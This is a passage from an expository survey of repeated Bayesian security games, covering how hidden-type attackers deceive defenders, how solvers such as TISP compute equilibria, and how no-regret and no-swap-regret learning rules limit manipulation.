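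Chen and colleagues describe the first result as close to the best equilibrium, in which they say the types would earn 6 and 5.33. No equilibrium can have these earnings, because both types have the same payoffs in this game and the one earning 5.33 could earn 6 by copying the other. The extra term models player 2 as learning immediately of any change in player 1's probabilities. In an equilibrium, a secret change in player 1's plan does not affect how player 2 interprets what it sees. The result without the extra term has lower payoffs but is closer to an equilibrium.

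The guarantee for TISP covers only zero-sum games. It bounds epsilon, the most a player could gain by deviating, by

T × (d × U + c/√n),

where d is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest sample point, U is T times the range of payoffs in one round, n is the number of training steps and c is a constant. This is a loose bound. For the running example over ten rounds with d = 0.01, the first term alone allows an error of 3, when the attacker's total is a little over 10.

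The proof relies on averaging strategies over training and between sample points. This is safe in a zero-sum game because the equilibria are interchangeable. In other games, an average of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. For example, if the two people in the narrow corridor each step left with probability 0.7, either would do better to step left every time.

### How accurate was the learner?

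In ten-round games with two attacker types, the policy-gradient version reached an average epsilon of 0.88 in zero-sum games and 0.89 in general-sum games. The worst of the five games in each set had an epsilon of 1.22 for zero-sum and 1.12 for general-sum. When the program knew the rules of the game instead of learning from sampled play, the averages fell to 0.45 and 0.61. A recurrent network, which reads the whole history, had average epsilons of 15 and 35. With three types, the zero-sum epsilon rose to 1.89. The caption to these results lists two targets, but the paper's appendix describes two targets as an easier setting, so the main games may have had more.

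Chen and colleagues also compared TISP with Nguyen and colleagues' exact program. The comparison appears among their general-sum results and averages over 21 priors. With two targets, the epsilons were:

| Rounds | Exact program | TISP, policy gradient | TISP, regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.00000001 | 0.053 | 0.008 |
| 4 | about 0.000001 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| 6 | about 0.00001 | 0.211 | 0.190 |
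| 7 | out of memory | 0.267 | 0.251 |
| 10 | out of memory | 0.473 | 0.499 |

The appendix, which also covers the odd-numbered rounds, shows that the exact program failed from round seven on, when there were only 127 attack histories. The experiments ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so this is not a firm limit on exact methods. TISP could handle longer games but was far less accurate than the exact program in the games that both could solve. Chen and colleagues put TISP's error in the longer games at about 0.1% of the total payoff.

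Li and Shamma's linear programs could already solve the zero-sum version with two targets and ten rounds exactly, using little computation. TISP's advantage is in general-sum games and in games whose state changes from round to round, such as pursuit on a grid.

### Why the belief is not enough

Basing the defender's coverage on its belief alone can rule out every exact equilibrium, even in the two-round running example. Suppose the defender's coverage in round two depends only on its belief. There are four ways the types could behave in round one:

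- **Both types split their attacks in the same proportions.** The belief is then 1/2 after either attack, so the coverage in round two is also the same after either attack. The first attack has no later effect, and each type should attack myopically. Type A is willing to split its attacks only if the coverage of target 1 is 3/4, and type B only if it is 1/4. Both cannot be true.
- **Both types always attack the same target, say target 1.** The defender then guards it for certain in round one, and neither type gets anything. If type B switched to target 2, it would get 3 immediately and at least 3/4 in round two. By staying, it can get at most 3 in total, so it would switch.
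- **Type A attacks target 1 more often than type B does.** An attack on either target is then evidence for the type that prefers it, and the only equilibrium coverage of that target in round two is 3/4. Type A can expect 3/4 in round two if it starts at target 1 and 9/4 if it starts at target 2. It is willing to start at target 1 only if the coverage there in round one is at most 3/8. Likewise, type B is willing to start at target 2 only if the coverage there is at most 3/8. But with one guard the two coverages add up to 1.
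- **Type A attacks target 1 less often than type B does.** An attack on target 1 now suggests type B, so the defender moves most of its coverage to target 2. By starting at target 1 instead of target 2, type A would gain 3/2 in round two and lose at most 1 in round one. It would therefore always start at target 1, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument holds for both the zero-sum and general-sum versions. The actual equilibrium has coverage of 2/3 at the target just attacked, so to play it the defender must remember where the attack was, even though its belief has not changed.

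TISP can still come close because it averages between sample points. The exact coverage of target 1 jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 as the belief in type A passes 1/2, but the averaged coverage rises smoothly. If the nearest sample points are 0.49 and 0.51, and more distant points are ignored, the averaged coverage reaches 2/3 at a belief of about 0.504. If each type attacks its favourite target with probability 0.504 in round one, an attack on target 1 produces exactly this belief, and an attack on target 2 produces a belief of about 0.496. This small difference in belief shows which target was attacked last. Neither type can gain by deviating, and the defender can gain less than 0.01.

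The proof of TISP's guarantee does not fully establish that training reaches such a point. Its bound applies to an average of the complete strategies from training, including their play in later rounds, but the finished program looks up later play from the current belief. If training settled on exactly even attacks in round one, the belief would stay at 1/2 and the program could cover both targets evenly in round two. Type A could then attack target 1 twice and collect 3 instead of 2.5. The small errors in the two-round tests suggest that this was not a serious problem there.

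In zero-sum games, the defender can replace the belief with a different short summary of the past, which Li and Shamma call regret. For each type, regret compares the payoff that type would have collected so far with its ceiling for the whole game. In the two-round example, both ceilings are 2.5. An attack on target 1 in round one would have given type A 1.5 on average and type B 0.5, so type A may still collect 1 and type B 2. In round two, the defender must cover target 1 with probability at least 2/3 to hold type A to 1, and at most 2/3 to hold type B to 2. Regret therefore determines the coverage exactly, while the belief does not. As with Blackwell's method, the defender does not need to know the attacker's strategy.

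*An LP approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma, 2017) extends this to games in which both players have hidden types. Each player then tracks its regret for each possible opponent type and the opponent's belief about that player's type.

### Newer solvers

Recent work has made some related games far easier to solve. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games in which players move continuously and one side has a secret. It proves that if the informed player has I possible types, that player never needs to randomize over more than I actions at a time. This is because the informed player randomizes only to split the opponent's belief, and a split into at most I beliefs is always enough. The uninformed player never needs to randomize over more than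 I + 1 actions. With two types and ten steps, this leaves about 1,000 action sequences for the informed player and 59,000 for the uninformed player, however many actions are available.

Ghimire and colleagues used this result to solve a model of an American football play with 22 players, in which the offence knows whether it will run or pass. With only ten values for each component of a movement, an ordinary game tree would have about 10⁴⁴⁰ sequences. Their method solved the game in less than 30 minutes on a laptop. In the solution, the offence hides its plan for the first half second. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) builds on the same result for games with linear motion and quadratic costs.

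The result does not carry over directly to security games because it assumes that players with nothing to hide need not randomize. With only one possible type, the theorem would limit the attacker to a single action, but an attacker known to be type A needs to mix between two.

Some games have enough structure that an equilibrium can be constructed by hand. In *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025), an attacker moves through a network towards one of two possible goals, and the defender assigns resources to one of the goals after each move. The defender's rule depends on how close the attacker has come to the goal that seemed more likely at the start. If a move takes 2 units of time and brings the attacker 1.5 units closer to that goal than it has ever been, the defender assigns resources there with probability 3/4. If a move makes no new progress, the defender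 assigns resources to the other goal. An attacker heading for the more likely goal therefore faces the same expected defence on every route that avoids the other goal, so it is willing to randomise among those routes in a way that keeps the defender's rule optimal. This construction gives the equilibrium without a search of the game tree, but it is specific to this kind of game.

For general-sum games, *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) adapts counterfactual regret minimization, a method widely used for poker. The program plays the game against itself many times and shifts towards actions that would have done better. The paper's version, PBE-CFR, also keeps a set of beliefs and improves play at each decision point as if the game had reached it. It can therefore correct poor play after unexpected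 actions, which Nguyen and colleagues' program does not check.

Where Bayes' rule doesn't determine a player's beliefs, PBE-CFR ranks histories by plausibility and lets the player believe only in the most plausible ones that fit what it has seen. Konicki and colleagues prove that the method converges in two-player zero-sum games. For general-sum games their evidence is experimental, and the method performed well on medium-sized and large games. Like earlier exact methods, it works through the game tree, so a game with ten targets, one guard and ten rounds would have about 10¹⁸ histories for each attacker type unless a user adapted the method to ignore past guard positions.

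## What does deception gain against a defender who does not expect it?

In equilibrium, the defender allows for bluffing. A naive defender instead assumes that every past attack was myopic.

Suppose there are two rounds and the two types are equally likely. The naive defender covers both targets evenly in round one, then covers the target just attacked with probability 3/4, as if it knew the type. The last column gives the loss of a general-sum defender, who loses 2 from any successful attack:

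| Attacker and defender | Type A, round one | Type A, round two | Type A's total | General-sum defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic attacker, naive defender | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 2.25 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Equilibrium | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Deceptive attacker, naive defender | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 | 2.75 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

The first row assumes that type A splits its round-two attacks evenly, as a known type does in the general-sum equilibrium. The equilibrium row averages over the two possible first attacks. Type B's figures are the same by symmetry.

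In the same three cases, a zero-sum defender loses 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75. In both the zero-sum and general-sum versions, a naive defender loses 0.5 more to a deceptive attacker than to the myopic one it expects. Equilibrium play removes half of this extra loss in the zero-sum version and all of it in the general-sum version.

Guarding against deception also makes the defender do worse against a myopic attacker. A myopic type A that attacks target 1 twice gets 2.5 against the zero-sum equilibrium defender, 0.25 more than against a naive one. Over two rounds, a zero-sum defender should therefore be naive only if it thinks the attacker is more likely to be myopic than deceptive.

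### A mistake that lasts

In a longer game, the naive defender's mistake becomes much more expensive. After a first attack on target 2, it is certain that it faces type B. In the zero-sum version, it expects a known type B to attack target 1 three quarters of the time, because target 2 is now well guarded. Type A can therefore attack target 1 in every later round without raising suspicion, and gains 2.25 each time. The attacker's totals are:

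| Rounds | Myopic attacker, naive defender | Equilibrium | Deceptive attacker, naive defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.64 | 7.25 |
| 10 | 8.25 | a little over 10 | 20.75 |

A zero-sum defender who ignored the record and covered both targets evenly in every round would lose at most 1.5 per round. Over two rounds that is at most 3, and the naive defender loses slightly less than 3 even when the attacker fools it. Over three or more rounds, a fooled defender would have done better not to learn from the record. Over ten rounds, a defender should guard against deception if it believes the chance of facing a deceptive attacker is above about one in five.

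A little doubt does not help the naive defender much. Suppose that after the first attack it keeps a 1% suspicion that it faces type A. Each later attack on target 1 is only weak evidence for type A, because the defender expects type B to attack there often too. It takes twelve such attacks before the defender thinks type A is more likely and changes its coverage. In the general-sum version it takes six, because the defender expects a known type B to attack target 1 only half the time.

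### The same comparison in random games

Nguyen and colleagues compared the same three pairings in 220 random three-round games with two attacker types and five targets. They plotted the average payoffs of the defender and of each attacker type against the prior probability that the attacker was type 1. Deceiving a naive defender substantially raised the attacker's payoff and substantially lowered the defender's. Both effects shrank drastically when the defender expected deception.

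The paper gives no numbers for these effects, but their size can be roughly judged from the axes of its graphs, which are labelled from 1 to 17 for the attacker's total payoff and from −8 to −2 for the defender's. Being fooled therefore lowered the defender's total payoff by at most about 6 on average over three rounds, or 2 per round. In these games, the defender loses between 1 and 10 when an unguarded target is attacked.

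Nguyen and colleagues did not test a myopic attacker against a defender who expects deception, so their results show the benefit of caution but not its downside. Their games are also short, and if mistakes last as they do in the running example, naive defenders would lose much more in longer games.

### Defenders who count

A defender might not reason about types and instead guard wherever past attacks have done the most damage. Ahmadi and colleagues study how to manipulate players like this, whom they call count-based learners. These learners consider only how many times the other player has chosen each action, not the order of those choices.

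Ahmadi and colleagues' main example is empirical risk minimization (ERM), also known as follow the leader. The learner picks whichever action would have done best against all of the other player's past actions. This is sensible if the other player draws every action from the same probability distribution, but a manipulator can mislead the learner with its early actions and then exploit the learner's response. Ahmadi and colleagues compare this to a pool shark, who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money.

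In the general-sum running example, an ERM defender guards the target with more past attacks. Suppose it guards target 1 when the counts are equal. Type A can then alternate between the targets, starting with target 2, and never meet the guard. It gains 2 per round on average. The defender loses 2 per round, twice what it would lose by tossing a coin to choose which target to guard.

Ahmadi and colleagues measure the manipulator's advantage by the deception bonus, which is the payoff from its best sequence of actions minus the payoff from the best fixed mixed strategy it could announce in advance. The second payoff is a Stackelberg value with the attacker, instead of the defender, committing first. Type A's best announcement is to attack target 2 very slightly more than half the time. The defender would then always guard target 2, and type A would gain about 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 per round from its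 attacks on target 1. The deception bonus is therefore about 0.5 per round.

### Why randomizing does not count as deception

Earlier models often treat randomizing as deception, such as when a poker player bluffs with a certain probability. Ahmadi and colleagues treat it only as unpredictability. If a player announces a mixed strategy and keeps to it, the opponent cannot predict the next action but has no false belief about the probabilities. An ERM learner would also be right to treat the player's past actions as a guide to the future.

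This differs from hiding a type. In the long zero-sum game, type A can conceal its type by attacking both targets equally often in every round. Ahmadi and colleagues would not call this deceptive, because the attacker follows a fixed mixed strategy that it could announce. But type A's alternating attacks on the ERM defender are deceptive by their definition even if the defender knows its type, because the defender has a false belief about what the attacker will do next.

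### When is the bonus large?

In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, each player chooses a or b. The manipulator wins 1 from the learner if the choices differ and loses 1 if they match. The learner also has a safe option c, which gives the manipulator nothing and the learner a tiny positive payoff.

The manipulator's best announced strategy is to choose a and b equally often, which earns it nothing. But if it alternates between b and a, starting with b, an empirical risk minimization (ERM) learner plays a, b, c, b, c, b and so on. After the first round, the learner takes the safe option, c, whenever the manipulator has played a and b equally often. Whenever b is ahead, the learner tries to match b, but the manipulator plays a and wins. Over 100 rounds, the manipulator wins 51.

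The bonus is zero in another of their games, because one of the learner's actions is better than the other whatever the manipulator does, so the learner chooses it regardless of the record. This cannot happen in a security game with one guard, because the defender does best by guarding whichever target is attacked.

Ahmadi and colleagues also show that the manipulator may need to sacrifice immediate payoff. In one game, it can get a payoff of 1 per round by always making the best immediate choice. If it instead gives up payoff in every other round, it can lure the learner into an action that gives the manipulator an arbitrarily large payoff in the rounds between.

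### How hard is it to plan the best deception?

Finding the best sequence against ERM can be extremely hard. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the manipulator has only five actions but cannot reach the jackpot before round 12,901, because it must first balance several counts exactly.

They prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof starts from a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of conditions they must meet. In the corresponding game, the manipulator has two actions for each variable, one that sets it to true and one that sets it to false. An ERM learner makes the jackpot available only after the manipulator has set every variable exactly once and met every condition. Finding the best sequence of actions therefore solves the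 puzzle.

Even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games. However, the proof uses jackpots that grow with the size of the puzzle. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether zero-sum games are still hard if the payoffs are whole numbers that grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

The result offers little protection to a defender with few targets. Because an ERM learner ignores the order of past actions, a program needs to store only the best total for each possible set of action counts. Over 100 rounds, there are about 5,000 such sets with two targets and about 97 million with five, and an ordinary computer can handle either number.

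The manipulator does not need to know the learner's exact rule either. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a learner who uses one of several known rules and remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds. The manipulator tries a sequence of actions designed for each rule and shifts towards the sequences that earn the most. In a long game, this method earns at least about half of the best possible payoff, provided the manipulator has a neutral action to clear the learner's memory.

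### How large is the bonus in random games?

Ahmadi and colleagues measured the bonus against ERM in games with random payoffs between −1 and 1, with 500 games per data point. They varied the number of actions in 25-round games and the number of rounds in three-action games.

The average bonus from deception was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games, where it was consistently low. As the number of actions increased, the bonus rose in zero-sum games but stayed roughly flat in general-sum games. In both, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that random general-sum games often contain outcomes that suit both players, which leaves less to gain from deception.

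That explanation is little reassurance to a general-sum defender in a security game, because a guard at the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The two sides therefore disagree about where the guard should be, even if their payoffs do not sum to zero. In the general-sum running example, the bonus is a quarter of the attacker's total payoff.

The measure also combines the gain from planning ahead with the gain from predicting the learner's next action. An ERM learner adds no randomness beyond what is already in the record, so a manipulator who knows the rule can predict that action exactly. Even a manipulator who never planned ahead could therefore earn some of the bonus. In the running example, type A could earn the whole bonus by attacking the unguarded target each time.

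### Learning rules that limit manipulation

A defender can avoid being predictable by randomizing. A learning rule is usually considered good if it has low regret. A learner's regret is the total payoff it would have received from the best single action in hindsight, minus the total it actually received. A no-regret rule keeps the average regret per round close to zero in a long game, whatever the opponent does.

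Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why no deterministic rule can do this. An opponent who knows the rule can make the learner's next choice worth 0 and every alternative worth 1. The learner then scores 0 in every round, although at least one action would have scored 1 in at least half of them. Type A does this to the ERM defender by alternating its attacks.

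Under exponential weights, a popular no-regret rule, the defender chooses each guard position with a probability that grows with how much a guard there would have saved so far. In the general-sum example, the better of the two fixed positions would stop at least half of the attacks. A no-regret defender therefore loses little more than 1 per round in a long game, even if the attacker knows the rule.

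The guarantee is weak in short games. Hartline's bound allows an extra loss of about 0.33 per round over 100 rounds and 0.03 over 10,000. Over ten rounds it allows 1.05, which guarantees little because the defender can never lose more than 2 per round.

### Can an attacker still manipulate a no-regret defender?

A no-regret rule protects the defender's payoff, but the attacker may still gain by manipulating the rule. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what a player can earn against a no-regret learner with a benchmark, the payoff from announcing the best mixed strategy. Under mild conditions, the player can always earn almost the benchmark by playing that strategy every round and letting the learner adapt. In the long run, it cannot earn more than the benchmark if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions.

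The running example shows this limit. Suppose type A attacks target 2 for the first half of a long game, while the defender learns to guard it, and then attacks target 1 for the second half. The guard stays at target 2 for almost all of the second half, because target 2 still has more past attacks. Type A earns almost nothing in the first half and 3 per round in the second, for an average of 1.5, which it could also have earned by announcing its mix.

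With three or more actions, some no-regret learners do worse. Deng and colleagues study mean-based learners, a class that includes exponential weights. These learners rarely choose an action whose past total is well behind another's. In the following game, the first number is the manipulator's payoff and the second is the learner's:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
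| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No announced strategy earns the manipulator more than 0. Suppose instead that it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, while Mid's total falls to −500. After the switch, Left soon loses its small lead and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply, but its total takes the rest of the game to recover. The manipulator earns 2 in nearly all of the last 500 rounds, which averages about 1 per round over the whole game.

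The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no single action would have given it more. It therefore has no regret, although it could have earned almost 500 by playing Mid instead of Right. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point about this example and concludes that these learners are predictable but not necessarily exploitable. A manipulator can sometimes gain without making the learner worse off.

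### Swap regret

A stricter standard, no swap regret, prevents this kind of manipulation. For each action, the learner checks whether another action would have done better in just the rounds where it chose that action. In the example, a learner who had switched to Right would judge Right only on the rounds it spent there. Mid would look better almost immediately, and the manipulator would lose 2 per round once the learner moved to Mid.

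Deng and colleagues prove that a manipulator facing a no-swap-regret learner can do no better in the long run than it would with the best announced strategy. If the learner has only two actions, every no-regret rule also has no swap regret. This is because the only additional change to consider is exchanging the two actions everywhere, and the gain from that is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other.

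Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, show that low swap regret is also necessary for a learning rule to be safe from manipulation in every game. If a learner can suffer swap regret of R, then in some game a manipulator can earn R/2 more than it could by announcing a strategy.

In security games with one guard, unlike games in general, any no-regret rule limits the attacker's long-run average payoff to that of its best announced mix, however many targets there are. Suppose a guard saves the same amount at every target. Always guarding the most attacked target would stop every attack there, so a no-regret defender must stop at least about as many attacks in total. The attacker can influence which attacks fail, but it cannot reduce their number below this. Any record of play that meets this condition can be split into parts, each of which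 the attacker could have produced by announcing a mix, so the attacker's average payoff cannot exceed that of the best announcement. The same argument works with unequal savings if each stopped attack is weighted by what the guard saved.

These rules need no prior over attacker types, because a general-sum defender can use its own payoffs to work out what each guard position would have saved. A zero-sum defender's losses depend on the attacker's hidden type, so it cannot do this, but it can use Blackwell's method, which keeps a separate score for each type. Mansour and colleagues study Bayesian games in which the learner has the private type and the manipulator does not, so those games do not cover a defender who faces an attacker with a hidden type.

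Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, show that a manipulator can sometimes exploit a group of defenders who learn separately, even if every member uses a no-swap-regret rule. Sharing private random numbers would let the group act as a single learner. Without them, Collina and colleagues' solution requires computing a Nash equilibrium in every round, and they prove that, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast method exists for games in general.

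### What does the manipulator need to know?

Most of these results assume that the manipulator knows the learner's rule and payoffs. Planning may be difficult even with this knowledge. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that in general-sum games against mean-based learners, it is NP-hard to get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best payoff.

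In zero-sum games, they show that a manipulator can get close to the best payoff against any no-regret learner by making the best immediate reply in every round. This is consistent with Ahmadi and colleagues' hardness result for zero-sum games, which concerns ERM, because ERM is not a no-regret rule. Against a no-regret learner, the manipulator can gain so little beyond the value of the game that careful planning hardly matters.

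*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), by the same researchers, measures that remaining gain for a family of no-regret rules that includes exponential weights. If the learner adapts slowly, the manipulator profits while the learner is still trying bad actions. If the learner adapts quickly, the manipulator can profit by alternating its play to keep the learner a step behind. By balancing these two risks, the learner limits the manipulator's total gain to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 100, or 0.01 per round.

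A real attacker would rarely know the defender's rule in such detail. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers a manipulator who receives advice about the learner's algorithm. Against a no-swap-regret learner, this advice helps the manipulator little in the long run, because the best announced strategy is already optimal.

### What does the defender give up?

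The main drawback of no swap regret is slower learning. Mansour and colleagues give standard bounds on total regret over T rounds with N actions, which grow like √(T log N) for ordinary regret and √(TN log N) for swap regret. A defender with one guard and ten targets has ten actions, so it may need about ten times as many rounds for an equally strong guarantee.

Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, found in simulations that a no-swap-regret learner can earn less than its opponent because it learns more slowly. The usual way to build a no-swap-regret rule is to run one no-regret rule for each action and divide the feedback among them, which slows each one's learning. They paired such a learner with an exponential-weights learner in a game where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Over 1,000 rounds, the no-swap-regret learner averaged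 0.36 per round and its opponent 0.70. When they raised the slower learner's learning rate to compensate, the averages became nearly equal. The same adjustment worked less well in auctions with 20 possible bids. None of the opponents deliberately manipulated the learner, so these simulations show what a learner can lose by using a no-swap-regret rule, but not how much the rule protects it from manipulation.

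Protection can also take a long time to work if the learner has little at stake. In an example of Hartline's, the manipulator gains 1 whenever the learner makes a mistake that slightly lowers its own payoff. If each mistake lowers the learner's payoff by 0.01, a learner with an average swap regret of 0.01 could make it in every round. The manipulator would then gain 1 per round, although its best announced strategy gains nothing. A defender could be in this position if it barely cares which of two sites it guards but the attacker cares a great deal.

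## Does deception still pay when the defender moves first?

In the Stackelberg version, the attacker sees the defender's coverage for the round before choosing a target, but doesn't know where the guard will stand.

In most applied security models, the defender moves first. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) describe this in *Playing Games for Security* as a common way to model attackers and defenders. It suits places where an attacker can watch the patrols for weeks before striking. Vasal (2020) points out in *Stochastic Stackelberg games* that a defender who commits first can sometimes get a higher payoff than in a Nash equilibrium.

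### What is moving first worth?

Suppose the general-sum defender in the running example knows that it faces type A. When both sides move at once, it covers target 1 with probability 3/4 and loses 1 on average. If it moves first, it can lower that coverage very slightly so that type A strictly prefers target 1, where the guard usually is. The defender then loses only about 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Most models leave out the reduction and assume that an attacker with several equally good targets picks the one the defender prefers, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

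This advantage disappears if the two types are equally likely and the defender can't tell them apart. If the defender covers target 1 with probability between 1/4 and 3/4, each type attacks its favourite target and the defender loses 1 on average. Outside that range, both types attack the same poorly guarded target and the defender loses at least 1.5. A defender who moves first therefore loses 0.5 less per round if it knows the type. When both sides move at once, learning the type openly doesn't reduce the defender's loss.

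The defender now has more reason to learn from past attacks, so the attacker can do more harm by misleading it. Suppose there are two rounds, and the defender chooses coverage at the start of each. If the defender treated the first attack as proof of the attacker's type, type A could again give up 1 in round one to gain 1.5 more in round two.

The equilibrium play is therefore the same as when both sides move at once, with first attacks that reveal nothing:

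| Two rounds, general-sum | Attacker's total | Defender's loss, both move at once | Defender's loss, defender moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides know the type | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the attacker knows it | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

Moving first halves the defender's loss to a known attacker, but this benefit disappears when the attacker's type is hidden. Uneven coverage in round one doesn't help. If the defender covers target 1 more than half the time, both types attack target 2 and the defender loses more than 1 in that round.

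In the zero-sum version, moving first doesn't change the totals. The defender's best strategy when both sides move at once already limits the attacker to 2.5 on average, even if the attacker knows that strategy. The attacker can also secure 2.5 without looking at the coverage.

### A theorem about myopic attackers

Nguyen and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about a small class of repeated Stackelberg games. These games have two targets, two attacker types and one guard, with all rewards positive and all penalties negative. The defender must choose a single coverage after each history rather than randomize among several. They proved that every such game has an equilibrium in which the attacker plays myopically in every round. They see this as some justification for earlier research on repeated Stackelberg games, which assumed myopic attackers.

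The theorem does not cover games with more than two targets or more than two types. It proves that at least one such equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it.

Even within these limits, the theorem appears to be too strong as stated, because the two-round running example contradicts it. If both types always attacked myopically, the defender would choose a first-round coverage at which they attack different targets, since this reveals the type with no extra loss. With coverage c at target 1, type A would give up 3 − 4c in round one by attacking target 2, and type B would give up 4c − 1 by attacking target 1. These amounts add up to 2, so at least one type would give up no more than 1 to gain 1.5 in round two by misleading the defender, and that type would not attack myopically. The theorem requires a caught attacker to take a loss, whereas in this example it gets 0. The contradiction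 remains with a penalty of 0.1, which lowers the gain from misleading only to about 1.48 and leaves the sum at 2.

Nguyen and colleagues also left open whether every repeated Stackelberg game of this kind has an equilibrium. The standard existence proof for finite games does not apply, because the defender can choose among infinitely many coverages. For example, suppose a known type A attacks target 2 whenever the two targets are equally good. The defender wants to cover target 1 with a probability as close to 3/4 as possible, but at exactly 3/4 its loss jumps from 0.5 to 1.5, so no coverage is best. Assuming that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers solves this problem in a single round. In a repeated game, however, a type that is indifferent between the targets in the current round may still care which attack the defender sees.

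Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing only a finite list of coverages and accepting an approximate equilibrium. Vasal's algorithm works backwards from the last round and solves a smaller problem for each possible belief. Its computation grows linearly with the number of rounds instead of doubly exponentially. It works only if each smaller problem has a solution, so it does not settle whether an equilibrium always exists.

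### Imitating another type

An attacker may also pretend to have different payoffs. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who tries a series of coverages, observes the attacker's response to each, and then chooses the best coverage for the type it has inferred. The attacker responds as a different type would, and keeps doing so after the learning ends. Gan and colleagues ignore payoffs during the learning phase because they assume the defender uses the final coverage for much longer.

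Their example uses the payoffs of type A. The attacker pretends to be neutral, gaining 1 at either target. The table shows one round after the learning has ended, for a defender who loses 2 from each successful attack:

| Type A's behaviour | Coverage of target 1 | Type A attacks | Type A's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3/4 | Target 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Poses as neutral | 1/2 | Target 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
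| Poses as type B and keeps up the act | 1/4 | Target 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Poses as type B, then drops the act | 1/4 | Target 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Posing as neutral doubles both type A's gain and the defender's loss. A neutral attacker would also be willing to attack target 1, so type A can attack it without ever revealing its true type. Type A would gain even more by posing as type B and then attacking target 1, but that attack would expose it. If it has to keep attacking target 2 to maintain the pose, it does worse than by being honest.

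Even coverage is the defender's maximin strategy in this example, which means it gives the best result against the worst possible attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that in any one-round Stackelberg security game of this kind, an attacker who can imitate any type can do no better than to lead the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy leaves every target partly but not fully covered, the attacker can do this by pretending its payoffs are the exact opposite of the defender's. The defender could have worked out this strategy from its own payoffs, so it has learned nothing useful.

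Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, prove a similar result and give the intuition for it. Whatever type the attacker imitates, the defender must do at least as well at the attacked target as at any other target it covers, because otherwise it would move some coverage to the attacked target. Within that limit, the attacker wants as little coverage as possible where it strikes. In the running example, an attack on target 1 requires at least as much coverage there as at target 2, so 1/2 is the lowest coverage type A can face.

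Nguyen and Xu also give an example with three targets and one guard. Against an honest attacker, the defender covers each target with probability 1/3. The attacker strikes target 3, and each side gets a payoff of 1/3. If the attacker imitates the type that benefits it most, the defender covers the targets with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The attacker still strikes target 3, but now gets 1, while the defender gets 0.

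The result depends on the structure of security games. Gan, Xu and colleagues study the same kind of imitation in Stackelberg games more broadly (*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*). Nguyen and Xu illustrate the difference with a couple choosing between opera and basketball. The leader prefers opera and the follower prefers basketball, but both get nothing if they go separately. The follower does best by pretending to want basketball whatever the leader chooses. The leader then chooses basketball too, and the follower gets 2 instead of 1. If the follower pretended to have payoffs opposite to the leader's, the follower would get only 4/3.

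Nguyen and Xu show that imitation never helps the attacker in zero-sum games. In their model, the defender knows its own payoffs, and a zero-sum attacker's payoffs are the reverse, so the defender plays its maximin strategy even if the attacker is honest. Hiding the type does help the attacker in the zero-sum version of the running example, where the defender doesn't know its own payoffs.

### A policy announced in advance

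To counter deception, Gan and colleagues have the defender commit to a policy, a rule that assigns coverage to each type the attacker might appear to be. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which type to imitate.

Suppose the attacker is either type A or truly neutral. If it appears neutral, the defender covers target 2 slightly less than target 1. A neutral attacker would then choose target 2, so type A must do the same to pass as neutral. Type A gets about 0.5 this way, less than the 0.75 it gets by being honest. If the attacker appears to be type A, the defender uses its usual coverage for that type. A neutral attacker posing as type A would have to attack the heavily guarded target 1 and get only 0.25. Neither type gains from imitating the other, and the defender loses almost exactly what it would lose to honest attackers.

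The policy has to depend on the attacker's apparent type. Gan and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler rule, which always sets target 2's coverage 0.01 below the learned coverage. This rule also makes posing as neutral unattractive, but it would make an honest type A switch from target 1 to target 2, raising the defender's loss from 0.5 to about 1.5.

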